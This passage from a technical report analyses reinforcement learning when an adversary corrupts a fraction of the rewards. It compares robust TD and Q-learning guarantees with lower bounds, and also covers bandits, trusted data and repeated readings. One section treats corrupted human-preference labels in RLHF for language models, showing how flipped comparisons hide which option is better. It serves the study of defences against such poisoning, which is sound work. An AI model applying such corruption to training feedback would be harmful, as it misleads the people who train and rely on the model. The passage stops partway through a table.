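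The guarantees also require a smaller ε than the model allows. Maity and Mitra define their model for ε below 1/2, but Theorem 2 requires N ≥ 4Lτ, which means at least about four samples per group. Since groups contain at most about 1/(12ε) samples, this is possible only for ε below about 1/48, or 2.1%. The statement of Theorem 3 includes no such limit, but its proof in the appendix assumes ε ≤ 1/192, or about 0.5%. Counting the retained samples more carefully would extend that proof to any fixed ε below 1/48, but with a longer burn-in.

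These limits on the corruption fraction ε come from the constants in the analysis. For independent data, de Juan and Mazuelas prove an error of order √ε for ε up to 0.4, using between 2 and 2.5 times as many groups as there are false samples. In their first Q-learning paper, Maity and Mitra state the trimmed mean's guarantee only for ε below 1/16, the value at which the lower and upper cut-offs would meet.

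### What Robust-TD must know and store

TD(0) needs only a discount factor, a step size and the current weights. Robust-TD also needs ε, the mixing time, the number of steps T and the limits r̄ and ρ, and the step size in Theorem 3 depends on ω too. *Towards Parameter-Free Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) points out that ω and the mixing time are difficult to estimate in practice. For uncorrupted data, *A Single Stepsize Suffices for Unprojected Linear TD(0)* (Lee and Orabona, 2026) proves guarantees for TD(0) with averaged weights without requiring ω, although the step size still depends on the mixing time.

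The threshold also contains the constant C from Theorem 2. Maity and Mitra prove that C exists but do not give its value, so anyone implementing the algorithm has to work it out from the proof or choose a threshold by trial and error.

Robust-TD uses the whole history of rewards at every step. With K = 10 features and a million records, TD(0) stores ten weights, while a direct implementation of Robust-TD stores up to ten million products and recalculates ten medians after each new record. Storing the states and rewards instead of the products takes less memory, but the amount still grows with the number of records. Maity and Mitra rejected separate estimates for each state because these estimates would need memory proportional to the number of states. But in a long run with few states, storing the history takes more memory than keeping a running total for each state.

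## Long horizons and rarely visited states

The one-state machine cannot show how the corruption error depends on the transitions or on how often the learner sees each state. With many states, an error in one state's reward affects the value of every state that can lead to it, and the learner may have very few records from some states.

### How discounting adds up reward errors

Suppose the learner knows the transition probabilities, but its estimate of the mean reward in state j is off by e(j). The Bellman equation is linear, so the error in V(s) is

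Σ N(s, j) e(j), with the sum over all states j,

where N(s, j) is the expected discounted number of visits to j when the process starts in s. For every s, these numbers add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). If every reward estimate is too high by δ, then every value is too high by exactly δ/(1−γ), whatever the transitions are. Discounting therefore multiplies a shared error by 10 at γ = 0.9 and by 100 at γ = 0.99, just as in the one-state machine.

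Reward errors of opposite sign partly cancel. In the two-state process that moves from either state to A or B with equal probability, N(A, A) = 5.5 and N(A, B) = 4.5 at γ = 0.9, so errors of +0.1 in A and −0.1 in B put V(A) off by only 0.1. At γ = 0.99 the two numbers are 50.5 and 49.5, and the error in V(A) is still 0.1. Sampling errors in the rewards of different states are independent, so some of them cancel like this, but an adversary can avoid cancellation by giving all its errors the same sign.

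Even so, the corruption error grows more slowly with the horizon than sampling error does in the worst case. A learner with clean data has to estimate the transitions as well as the rewards, and Pananjady and Wainwright quote a worst-case rate of 1/(1−γ)^1.5 for this problem. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a corruption error of order √ε/(1−γ) exceeds the sampling error once the learner has about 1/(ε(1−γ)) records per state. For ε = 0.01, this is 1,000 records at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99, so extra data keep helping for longer when the horizon is longer, even though both errors are larger.

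The factor of 1/(1−γ) depends on the adversary not corrupting the transitions. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* also allows false next states, with probability ε′, which adds a term of order ε′/(1−γ)² to its error bound. A small example shows why the horizon factor is squared. One machine yields a reward of 1 every day forever. Another yields the same daily reward but has about a 1% chance each day of breaking down permanently. If the learner sees separately drawn transitions and 1% of the next states may be false, it cannot tell the two machines apart. Their values are 10 and about 9.2 at γ = 0.9, and 100 and about 50 at γ = 0.99, so the unavoidable error, half the difference, grows from about 0.4 to 25.

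### The same hidden shift in every state

The two-process construction carries over to any number of states S. Both processes use the same transition matrix, which can be arbitrary. Every state has the clean reward distribution of the first one-state machine in process 1 and that of the second in process 2. The adversary applies the matching attack in every state. Because the transitions are the same and the attack makes the observed rewards match, the full records have the same distribution in both processes. This holds for a single trajectory as well as for independent records.

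Every state in process 1 has the same mean reward, so every state has the same value, and likewise in process 2. With the sharper pair of machines, any answer is off by at least

ρ√(ε/(1−2ε))/(1−γ)

in every single state of one process or the other, with probability at least 1/2 for any state chosen in advance. The largest error over states is therefore bounded below by the same number as in the one-state machine.

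The Euclidean error (the square root of the sum of the squared errors) is larger because the two value functions differ by the same amount in S states. The Euclidean distance between them is therefore √S times the one-state gap, and any estimate is at least half that distance from one of them. The table gives both lower bounds for ε = 0.01 and ρ = 1.

| Number of states | Largest error, γ = 0.9 | Euclidean error, γ = 0.9 | Largest error, γ = 0.99 | Euclidean error, γ = 0.99 |
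|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 101 | 10.1 | 1,010 |

Maity and Mitra state their lower bound in the Euclidean norm, for the class of all processes with a finite number of states S. Since S has no upper limit, the worst-case Euclidean error over this class is infinite. The bound is more informative for a fixed S, where it should include the factor √S.

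Under Huber contamination, the adversary can hide a shift of at most ρ√(ε/(1−2ε)) in any one state. Because the numbers N(s, j) are never negative, shifting every state's reward by the full amount in the same direction maximises the error in all states at once.

### The factors K and 1/ω² in Robust-TD's guarantee

With unlimited data, the bound on Robust-TD's squared error is proportional to εK/(ω²(1−γ)²). K is the number of features, and ω, the smallest eigenvalue of the features' average outer product, measures how well the data cover the features. If every state has its own indicator feature, K equals the number of states S, and ω is the share of time the process spends in its least visited state.

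The square of the many-state lower bound is proportional to εS/(1−γ)². For a table of states, the factor K is therefore unavoidable, and the squared bounds differ by a factor of 1/ω². A process that visits 100 states equally often has ω = 0.01, so the guarantee for the unsquared error is at least 100 times the lower bound. If one state accounts for only 0.1% of visits, the ratio is at least 1,000.

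Maity and Mitra offer an intuition for the factor: the learner has little data about a rarely visited state, which should help the adversary. They also say they have no lower bound to support the dependence on 1/ω². The intuition fits sampling error better than corruption error, because a rarely visited state has fewer records but the same proportion of false ones. Out of 10,000 records, a state with 1% of the visits has about 100, and the coin makes about one of them false. A state with 50% of the visits has 5,000, of which about 50 are false.

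The factor enters the proof because Robust-TD, in the tabular case, estimates π(s)R(s), where π(s) is the share of time spent in state s and R(s) is the mean reward there. The proof allows an error of order √ε in each of these products, and dividing by π(s) to recover R(s) magnifies it. This allowance is pessimistic, because the indicator feature for s is zero in every other state and cancels any false reward there. The adversary can therefore affect only a fraction επ(s) of the samples used to estimate π(s)R(s).

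However, Robust-TD itself has trouble with rare states. If there are 100 equally visited states and ε = 0.01, the algorithm uses groups of eight samples, and each group has a 7.7% chance of including a given state. More than 90% of groups therefore have an average of exactly 0 for that state, so the median is 0 whatever the rewards are. Robust-TD then converges to a value of 0 everywhere, even if every state gives a reward of 1 a day and has a true value of 10. The same happens at ε = 0.005, which is within the range that the proof covers. This report's calculation does not contradict the guarantee, which is very loose when ω is 0.01, but it does mean that a sharper analysis of the same algorithm could not remove the dependence on ω entirely.

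### Estimating each state's reward separately

A learner that can afford a table avoids the factor 1/ω² in the long run. Maity and Mitra do not give the following argument for policy evaluation, so it is a derivation made here, though its main ingredient is a theorem of theirs. The learner

1. estimates the transition probabilities by counting transitions,
2. applies a trimmed mean to the recorded rewards of each state separately, and
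3. solves the Bellman equation with these estimates.

Let P̂ and R̂ be the estimates. Subtracting the true Bellman equation from the estimated one shows that the largest value error is at most

(e_R + γe_P)/(1−γ),

where e_R is the largest error in any state's mean reward and e_P is the largest error, over states s, in the expected next value Σ P̂(s, s′)V(s′).

The second error disappears as data accumulate, because the adversary leaves the transitions alone. For the first, *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* supplies a bound on the trimmed mean under Huber contamination. Applied to all S states at once, it says that with probability at least 1−δ,

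e_R ≤ Cρ( √ε + √(log(8S/δ)/n) ),

where n is the number of visits to the least visited state and C is a constant. This version of the trimmed mean needs ε below about 4%.

If the process keeps returning to every state, n goes to infinity as the trajectory grows. In the limit, the largest value error is at most Cρ√ε/(1−γ), and the Euclidean error is at most √S times that. Both match the lower bounds up to a constant, with no factor of 1/ω. The method also does not require the mixing time, because the clean rewards from successive visits to the same state are independent draws from one distribution, even though successive states depend on each other.

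Rare visits still slow the learner down. The sampling part of e_R falls below the corruption part only after about log(8S/δ)/(επ) records, where π is the least visited state's share of the records. For S = 100, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, this takes about 110,000 records if π = 1% and 1.1 million if π = 0.1%.

Maity and Mitra first proved an upper bound for Q-learning with a corruption term of order √ε/(λ(1−γ)), where λ is the share of records from the least visited state-action pair. Their lower bound had no 1/λ factor. Their later batching algorithm closes this gap for tabular Q-learning with corrupted rewards. It divides the data into long batches, estimates the reward and expected next value for every pair from a whole batch, and updates the table once per batch. The corruption term becomes √ε/(1−γ), and λ remains only in the sampling term.

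Maity and Mitra credit the improvement to the lower variance of the batched updates. The old factor may also come partly from the analysis. In the earlier paper, the corruption term in the bound on each pair's estimated reward is already of order √ε, with no factor of λ. Because a pair's table entry changes only when the process visits it, the entry for a rarely visited pair picks up new errors as slowly as it corrects old ones. Once the reward estimates have settled and the step size is small, the earlier algorithm's error should also settle near √ε/(1−γ).

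For general features, part of the dependence on ω comes from the scale of the features. Suppose the one-state machine has a single feature equal to 0.1, so that ω = 0.01. The weight must then be ten times the value, and the unavoidable error in the weight is also ten times as large. Its square contains a factor of 100, or 1/ω, even though the error in the value has not changed. It remains open whether K and the second factor of 1/ω are necessary when there are too many states to list, which is when people use features. A learner that sees most states at most once cannot compute a trimmed mean for each.

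### When the adversary can choose where to strike

The argument for separate estimates relies on the coin. A strong adversary can instead spend its whole budget on one state.

Suppose the adversary may corrupt 1% of 100,000 records, and one state supplies 2% of the records. The adversary can then falsify 1,000 of that state's 2,000 rewards. If each record were instead corrupted independently with probability 1%, about 20 of the state's rewards would be corrupted, and the chance of corrupting half of them would be negligible. In general, the adversary can corrupt a fraction ε/π of the rewards in a state that supplies a share π of the records. Putting this fraction into the sharper lower bound gives the following approximate errors for ε = 0.01 and ρ = 1.

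| State's share of the records | Fraction of its rewards that can be false | Unavoidable error in its mean reward | The same error with an independent coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 4% | 25% | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 2.5% | 40% | 1.41 | 0.10 |
| 2% or less | 50% or more | limited only by known bounds on the mean | 0.10 |

The effect of a reward error on the values depends on how the process moves between states. At γ = 0.9, a reward error of 0.71 at the state with 4% of the records makes that state's value wrong by about 6.5 if the process stays there with probability 0.99 at each step. If the process instead draws each next state independently of the current one, the value is wrong by about 1. In both cases, the average value error, weighted by how often the process visits each state, is 0.04 × 0.71/(1−γ), or about 0.28. Spreading a hidden shift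 evenly over all states would give an average of 1.01. A concentrated attack therefore causes the largest value error at a state that the process rarely enters and rarely leaves.

### A lower bound that grows with the dimension

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turn a concentrated attack into a minimax lower bound. Their learner receives a fixed dataset and must find a good policy for a task that lasts H steps. Contamination is strong, and the adversary may falsify whole records, not only rewards. The class of problems is that of linear Markov decision processes, in which d known features determine the mean rewards and the transition probabilities linearly. A table of S states and A actions is the special case d = SA. Zhang and colleagues prove that some problem in the class forces a loss of order

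dHε,

where the loss is the expected total reward of the best policy minus that of the policy the learner picks.

The proof starts from the fact that at least one of the SA state-action pairs supplies at most 1/(SA) of the data. By using its entire budget on that pair, the adversary can corrupt a fraction SAε of the pair's rewards. With ten states, ten actions and ε = 0.001, an overall corruption rate of 0.1% becomes 10% for that pair.

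The two problems in the proof have the same transitions, arranged as a tree whose actions let the learner walk to a state and stay there. In the first, one known state-action pair gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.05, and no other pair gives any reward. In the second, the least-sampled pair also gives a reward of 1, with probability 0.1, but the adversary changes those rewards to 0 in the data. With H = 100 and three steps for walking, the best policy's expected total reward is about 4.9 in the first problem and 9.7 in the second. Because the two datasets can look the same, every policy falls at least 2.4 short of the best one in one of the problems, even if it divides its time between the two pairs.

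Under the theorem as stated, every algorithm has some problem on which it does better than this order with probability at most 1/4. The proof in the appendix supports only a weaker result. The two datasets coincide with probability at least 1/4, so every algorithm fails on one of the problems with probability at least 1/8. The expected loss is still of order dHε.

This bound measures lost reward, while Maity and Mitra's measures the error in an estimated value. Zhang and colleagues also assume that reward noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's and that mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, which is why their bound contains ε rather than √ε. H is a fixed number of steps without discounting and corresponds roughly to 1/(1−γ). The factor d comes from the adversary's freedom to choose its targets. Zhang and colleagues note that the attack needs only false rewards, and that the adversary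 can plan it from the data-collecting distribution without seeing the actual records. The adversary must still be able to choose its targets, which a Huber adversary cannot do.

Under strong contamination, poor coverage increases the error. When the data cover all the features, an algorithm by Zhang and colleagues has a corruption error of order (σ+H)H²ε/ω, where σ bounds the reward noise and ω is the smallest eigenvalue, as before. Since ω is at most 1/d, this error is at best of order dε, ignoring σ and H. It matches the lower bound in d and ε but has a higher power of H. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead limits the total corruption ζ over n episodes. For linear problems, its corruption term is of order ζd/n, which matches the known lower bound.

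Zhang and colleagues leave open how the error depends on the dimension in offline policy evaluation, where the data may come from a different policy than the one being evaluated. This report uses their two problems to answer part of this question. The policy that goes to the least-sampled state-action pair and stays there earns 0 in the first problem and 9.7 in the second. When the two problems produce the same dataset, any estimate of this policy's value is therefore off by at least 4.8 in one of them. The error again grows as dHε.

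If the policy under evaluation collects its own data, the effect of corruption depends on which values the learner wants to estimate. The estimated value of a rare state is still vulnerable, as in the table above. The average value over the states that the policy visits is much less vulnerable when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The learner can clip every recorded reward to that range, average them all and divide by 1−γ. A strong adversary that changes only rewards can then move the result by at most ε/(1−γ), regardless of the number of states.

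## When value errors lead to worse decisions

People usually estimate values to choose between policies, and a large error in the values does not always change the choice. Suppose the one-state machine has two levers. Lever A gives an average reward of 1 a day and lever B gives 0.8, so at γ = 0.9 they are worth 10 and 8. If corruption raises both estimated rewards by 100, the learner values the levers at 1,010 and 1,008. Both estimates are off by 1,000, but the learner still picks A. If corruption instead lowers A's estimated reward by 0.15 and raises B's by 0.15, the learner values the levers at 8.5 and 9.5. Each estimate is off by only 1.5, but the learner picks B, which has a clean value 2 lower than A's. This difference between the clean value of the best policy and the clean value of the policy the learner follows is the decision loss.

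In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to every reward changes the value of every policy equally, so their ranking stays the same. But if only one state's rewards look too high, the learner will favour policies that visit that state more often. Even a uniform shift can do harm in tasks that end when the learner reaches a goal. If each step before the goal has a reward of −1, the shortest route is best. If every recorded reward is 2 too high, each step appears to have a reward of +1, and never reaching the goal appears best.

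To compare two policies in general, let N₁(j) and N₂(j) be the expected discounted number of times that each policy uses the state-action pair j, and let e(j) be the error in that pair's estimated mean reward. The error in the difference between the two values is

Σ (N₁(j) − N₂(j)) e(j), with the sum over all pairs j.

If every e(j) is at most e in size, this sum is at most 2e/(1−γ). It reaches that limit only if the policies visit no pairs in common and the errors push their values in opposite directions. For two policies that spend 90% of their discounted time in the same way, the limit is a tenth as large. A hidden shift in the same direction everywhere, which is the most damaging attack on policy evaluation, doesn't affect this choice because it changes both values by the same amount.

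### Q-learning with corrupted rewards

Q-learning looks for the best policy by estimating Q*(s, a), the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. It keeps a table with one entry for each pair. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← (1−α)Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ], with the maximum over all actions a′.

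The learner then follows the greedy policy, which picks the action with the highest entry in each state.

False rewards can reverse the order of the estimated action values. In the five-state example from Maity and Mitra's first Q-learning paper, two actions in the first state differ only in their immediate rewards. With the constant d set to 1, the left action has a reward of 1 and the right action has a reward of −1. Suppose an adversary corrupts a fraction ε = 0.01 of the rewards, reporting −C for left and +C for right. Any C above 99 then makes Q-learning converge to values that favour the right action, and choosing it loses 2 units of reward. A learner that used the median observed reward for each action would avoid this mistake, because the clean rewards are noiseless.

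The robust version Maity and Mitra presented at ICML in 2026 replaces r with a trimmed mean of all rewards recorded so far for the same pair. Like Robust-TD, it sets an estimate to zero if its size exceeds a threshold. A learner who doesn't know a limit on the clean rewards can use a threshold that grows as a power of time, because such a threshold eventually exceeds any fixed limit. The growing threshold complicates the proof because a rare bad estimate can now be very large, which would make the bound from the usual concentration inequality useless. Maity and Mitra instead use a 1987 inequality by Shamir and Spencer, which suits quantities that are almost always small and never exceed some crude limit.

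With high probability, the largest error in the table after T steps is at most of order

1/(λ^(3/2)(1−γ)^(5/2)√T) + ρ√ε/(λ(1−γ)),

where λ is the share of records from the least visited pair, and the first term leaves out logarithms and the scale of the rewards. The second term does not depend on the size of the false rewards.

Maity and Mitra's lower bound for the same problem is of order ρ√ε/(1−γ). For every algorithm, there is a process on which the largest error is at least of this order with probability at least 1/4, even if the learner sees a reward for every state-action pair at every step. The proof uses the same two one-state machines as the bound for policy evaluation. The probability is 1/4 because Maity and Mitra use the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which gives a lower bound of only 1/2 on the sum of the two failure probabilities. The simpler argument used for policy evaluation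 gives a lower bound of 1 on this sum, so the theorem also holds with probability at least 1/2.

Both machines have only one action, so the learner cannot choose a worse one, however wrong its estimate is. The theorem therefore proves a lower bound on estimation error but not on decision loss.

### Testing the policy on clean rewards

Most of the simulations in the ICML paper measure errors in the Q-value table. One uses a process with 25 states and 10 actions, in which the adversary shifts corrupted rewards by −10,000. Ordinary Q-learning makes large errors, while the robust version settles near Q*. In three standard test environments, Maity and Mitra also measure how well the learned policy performs when the rewards are clean.

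In FrozenLake, the learner crosses an 8 × 8 grid with holes in it and earns 1 for reaching the goal. With probability ε, the adversary replaces this reward with a negative number between −10 and −10⁹. At ε = 0.1, even −10 lowers the average recorded reward at the goal from 1 to −0.1, so reaching the goal looks worse than not reaching it.

CliffWalking has the opposite problem. Each step has a reward of −1 and stepping off the cliff has a reward of −100, but the adversary sometimes reports a large positive reward for a fall. At ε = 0.1, any false reward above 900 makes the average reported reward for a fall positive. The rewards recorded in training can then rise while the policy gets worse. To avoid being misled by them, Maity and Mitra paused training at intervals and ran the greedy policy in a clean copy of the environment, where the best route takes 13 steps and gives a total reward of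 −13. They did the same in Taxi, where the adversary punishes some successful drop-offs, running 200 clean test episodes after every 100 training episodes.

They report that the robust versions ended up near Q* across these environments, while ordinary Q-learning made significant errors. In FrozenLake, the robust version's greedy policy also came closer to the clean optimum. These runs used corruption levels of 10%, 20% and 30%, all above the 1/16 limit in their first paper's guarantee for the trimmed mean, so they provide evidence about performance where that guarantee does not apply. But as in the Robust-TD simulations, most of the false rewards were extreme and so easy to filter out.

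### A choice that the records cannot settle

A second action is enough to turn the estimation error into a decision loss. Let action 0 always pay 0, and let the learner know this. Action 1 has one of the two reward distributions from the sharper construction, with mean B in process 1 and −B in process 2, where

B = ρ√(ε/(1−2ε)).

The adversary again makes the records of action 1 look the same in both processes. The learner should choose action 1 in process 1 and action 0 in process 2.

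Let pₜ be the probability that the learner chooses action 1 at step t. This probability is the same in both processes, because everything the learner sees has the same distribution. Experimenting doesn't help, since trying action 1 more often only produces more of the same records. The expected loss at step t is (1−pₜ)B in process 1 and pₜB in process 2. These add up to B, so the learner loses at least B/2 in one of them. Adding up the discounted losses over all steps gives B/(1−γ) for the two processes together, so in one of them the decision loss is at least

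B/(2(1−γ)).

For ε = 0.01, ρ = 1 and γ = 0.9, B is about 0.101 and the forced loss is about 0.505. The best policy in process 1 is worth 1.01, so the learner gives up half of what it could have earned. A learner that picks its action by tossing a fair coin every day loses exactly this much in both processes, and no rule has a smaller worst-case loss. A learner that commits permanently to one action risks losing the full 1.01.

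The forced loss doubles if the learner doesn't know the reward of action 0 either. In the first process, action 1 has mean reward B and action 0 has mean reward −B, and the second process swaps these means. The wrong action now loses 2B per step, so the expected loss is at least B/(1−γ) in at least one of the two processes.

This problem is close to the worst case for a learner with unlimited data on every state-action pair, if the adversary's distributions stay fixed. The learner can estimate each mean reward to within B and find the best policy for those estimates. Each policy's estimated value is then off by at most B/(1−γ), so the chosen policy is at most 2B/(1−γ) worse than the best one. The worst-case loss therefore grows as 1/(1−γ), like the value error.

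This bound is much tighter than one derived from the Q-table alone. If we know only that every entry is within Δ of Q*, the greedy action can be 2Δ worse than the best one at every step, which adds up to 2Δ/(1−γ). Since Δ can be as large as B/(1−γ), this gives 2B/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and ρ = 1, that is about 2,020, compared with 20.2 from the argument about policies. The Q-table bound is looser because it allows the errors in different entries to be unrelated, while errors caused by wrong rewards must all be consistent with one set of rewards.

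Corruption need not affect the choice if the best action is far enough ahead. In a one-state machine, a learner whose estimates are within B of the true means picks the right action whenever the gap exceeds 2B, or about 0.202 in the example. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (2021) assumes that the best option's mean, minus the possible bias in its estimate, exceeds every other option's mean plus its bias. If the gap only just meets such a condition, the learner needs more samples. Altschuler and colleagues, who look for the option with the highest median, show that the number of samples needed depends on an "effective gap", which allows for this uncertainty. The number usually grows as one over the effective gap squared, so if corruption reduces the gap to a third of its size, the learner needs about nine times as many samples.

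### Why total regret grows while average loss stays constant

Bandit research measures decision losses by regret, the total expected reward the learner gives up over T rounds by not always choosing the best option. Under corruption, the learner earns clean rewards but sees only corrupted records, so regret counts clean rewards. With clean records, good algorithms try worse options less and less often. Their regret on a fixed problem grows only as log T, so their average loss per round goes to zero.

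In the two-action example, the learner cannot tell from the records which action is better. In one of the processes it loses at least B/2 per round on average, so its regret there is at least BT/2, which grows linearly with T. *Corruption-Tolerant Bandit Learning* (Kapoor, Patel and Kar, 2019) similarly gives a lower bound of order ηT, where η is the corruption probability, called ε here.

Their bound contains η, while B is of order √ε. As in policy evaluation, the difference comes from what the learner knows about the clean rewards. The table shows the results of the two-action argument for three classes at ε = 0.01.

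| What the learner knows about action 1 | B | Forced loss per round | Forced regret over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The variance is at most 1 | 0.101 | 0.051 | 50,500 |
| Rewards are normal with variance 1 | 0.0127 | 0.0063 | 6,300 |
| Rewards lie between −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.0051 | 0.0025 | 2,500 |

In the last two rows, B is of order ε. Kapoor and colleagues' own algorithm has guarantees for normal rewards. *What You See May Not Be What You Get* (2019) describes it as a version of UCB that uses medians instead of means. UCB is a standard method that picks the option with the highest plausible average.

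An upper bound of a similar order holds in a harder setting. Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020), in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, study contextual bandits, in which a description of the options arrives at the start of each round and may depend on everything that happened before. For K options and noise with normal-like tails of scale σ, their algorithm's regret is at most of order

ση√(K log(1/η)) · T,

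plus terms that grow more slowly than T. The leading term does not depend on the range of the mean rewards, which matters when that range is much wider than the noise. Getting rid of this dependence was difficult. For the regression problem inside their algorithm, they prove that no method based on minimising a convex loss, including Huber's, can avoid it.

Regret is linear in the worst case, but many individual problems are easier. *CRIMED* (Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm for normal rewards with known variance whose regret grows only as log T when the gap between options is large enough for the given ε. For ε = 0.01 and variance 1, medians rank two options correctly in the long run when their means differ by more than about 0.025, twice the 0.0127 in the table. For smaller gaps, an adversary can make two problems with opposite rankings look the same. Agrawal and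 colleagues also prove that a learner with no known upper limit on ε cannot construct a valid confidence interval for a clean mean, so it may choose correctly but cannot be sure that the gap is large enough.

With a fixed total corruption budget C, the regret due to corruption does not grow with T here either. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) gives a corruption term of order KC in the regret and cites a lower bound of order C.

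### When people compare outcomes instead of scoring them

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train language models, people often see two trajectories and say which one they prefer. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers the first trajectory with probability

1/(1+e^(−d)),

where d is its total reward minus the total reward of the second. The learner estimates rewards that explain the recorded preferences, then looks for a policy that does well under them.

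The lower bound on value error has no direct counterpart here. Adding the same number to the total reward of every trajectory leaves every d unchanged, so even clean comparisons cannot determine a policy's absolute value. This does not matter for decisions because, as before, a shared shift does not change how the policies rank.

The lower bound on decision loss does carry over. Suppose two options differ in reward by b, and the learner has to find out which is better. If the first is better, the adversary always reports a preference for the second, and the other way round. Half of the recorded preferences then favour each option in both cases when

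b = log(1/(1−2ε)),

which is about 2ε for small ε. At ε = 0.01, b is 0.0202, and the learner loses at least 0.0101 in one of the two cases, however many comparisons it sees. The loss is of order ε rather than √ε because a comparison has only two possible results. An adversary who controls only these labels cannot enter a false reward of 100,000, or a rare jackpot.

Strong preferences cause a different problem. If d is 4.6, a person prefers the better option about 99% of the time, and a larger d can raise this by at most about one percentage point. With ε = 0.01, an adversary can therefore make a difference of 4.6 look the same as a difference of 50. The learner can still identify the better option, but not how much better it is. The size of the difference matters when the learner has to weigh a small chance of the worse outcome against some other disadvantage. Comparisons with intermediate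 outcomes can help determine it.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first provable methods for corrupted preference data. The adversary may change a fraction ε of the compared pairs, either by flipping the preference or by altering the trajectories. The methods find a set of reward functions that could plausibly explain the data, then choose the policy whose worst-case performance over this set is best.

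The harm from corruption depends on what the data cover. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, the successor paper by Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), reports that the earlier guarantees for limited coverage were of order ε^(1/4) for a first method and √ε for an improved one. At ε = 0.01, these are 0.32 and 0.1, ignoring constants.

Nika and colleagues extend the problem to several agents, each with its own preferences. They measure decision loss by the Nash gap, which adds up how much each agent could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. If the data cover every direction in the space of features, their method keeps this gap close to order ε. If the data cover only one equilibrium and single-agent departures from it, a second method has a weaker guarantee of √ε. Both methods are too slow to run in general. For a weaker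 notion of equilibrium, they give an algorithm with a √ε guarantee that runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly slower than polynomial time.

Nika and colleagues assume reward noise with normal-like tails, and the rate in their guarantees goes from nearly ε to √ε when the coverage gets worse. This √ε is an upper bound, so a better algorithm might still improve on it. The √ε in Maity and Mitra's lower bound comes instead from rare, large clean rewards, and no algorithm can avoid it.

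The coverage requirement is also stricter for comparisons than for numerical rewards. The learner sees only differences between trajectories, so it can't learn a feature's reward if the feature's total is always the same in both trajectories of a pair, however often the feature occurs. Nika and colleagues therefore need two coverage conditions, one on the differences to learn the rewards and one on the individual steps to learn the transitions.

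## Extra information that shrinks the error

The lower bound holds because two machines with different values produce the same records. To do better, a learner needs an observation that differs between the two machines, or a guarantee that corruption becomes rarer over time. Figures in this section without a named source are derivations and, unless stated otherwise, apply to the one-state machine with ρ = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, where the unavoidable value error is 1.01.

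### Trusted rewards

Suppose the learner also has n rewards that the adversary cannot corrupt, perhaps because someone checked them by hand. Their average typically misses the mean reward by about ρ/√n. With 100 trusted rewards the value error is about 1, and with 10,000 it is about 0.1. Roughly 1/ε trusted rewards give the same accuracy as unlimited corrupted ones.

Combining corrupted records with n trusted rewards helps surprisingly little. When n is at least 1/ε, even unlimited corrupted records can't reduce the error below the order of ρ/√n. If one machine pays +a and the other −a on one clean day in n, and both pay 0 on the other clean days, an adversary can hide the difference in the corrupted records. The n trusted rewards are all 0 with probability about 37%, and then they don't distinguish the machines either. With the largest a that the variance limit allows, the mean rewards are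 ±ρ/√(n−1), so every learner misses one of them by at least that much with probability at least 18%.

Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, reach a similar conclusion for bounded data. In their model each sample has its own known probability of corruption. If N(t) is the number of samples whose probability is at most t, the best squared error is of order

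min over t of ( 1/N(t) + t² ),

multiplied by the squared radius of the range. A learner can achieve this by choosing the best cut-off t, averaging the samples below it and discarding the rest. Suppose a million records have a 1% corruption probability. If the learner also has 1,000 trusted samples, it should use everything, because the formula gives about 0.0001 instead of 0.001. With 100,000 trusted samples, it should drop the million corrupted records. The switch comes at about 1/ε² = 10,000 trusted samples, not 1/ε, because corruption does less damage when the learner knows the range.

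Trusted data matter most when false records outnumber genuine ones. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies a learner with a large untrusted dataset and a few verified points. The untrusted data may only narrow the answer to a list of m candidates, but about log m verified points should then be enough to choose among them. For the pair of machines at ε = 1/2, where one always pays *a* and the other always pays −*a*, a single trusted reward identifies the machine. At ε = 0.01 the learner needs about a hundred trusted rewards, because the machines differ only in rare payments.

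*A Data Prism* (2017) applies the idea to crowdsourcing. Many workers each judge a random selection of yes-or-no facts, and only a fraction of the workers are reliable. The number of verified facts the learner needs depends on that fraction and the target accuracy, but not on the total number of facts.

Checking 100 rewards in each of 100 states takes 10,000 checks. A learner estimating the value of only one starting state can use far fewer. It runs the policy from that state, stops after each reward with probability 1−γ, and has only the last reward checked. That reward equals (1−γ)V on average. If the mean rewards lie between −1 and 1, about 200 such runs give a typical value error of at most 1.

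### Several readings of the same reward

Now suppose three instruments record every payment, and the adversary corrupts each reading independently with probability ε. If at least two readings are genuine, they agree, and the median of the three equals the clean reward. The median can therefore be false only if at least two readings are, which has probability

3ε²(1−ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³.

For ε = 0.01 this is 0.000298, or about one payment in 3,400. The medians are also Huber-contaminated, but with this much smaller corruption fraction, so the unavoidable error falls from order √ε to order ε.

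All three readings must be of the same payment, because payments from three different days are ordinary records, and their median doesn't estimate the mean.

The corruption of each reading must also be independent. If one coin toss decides whether all three readings are corrupted, the adversary can enter the same false number three times. The readings then agree, and the corruption fraction is still ε. The table gives the value error that a learner using medians can guarantee with unlimited data.

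| Readings of each payment | Probability that the median can be false | Value error |
|---|---|---|
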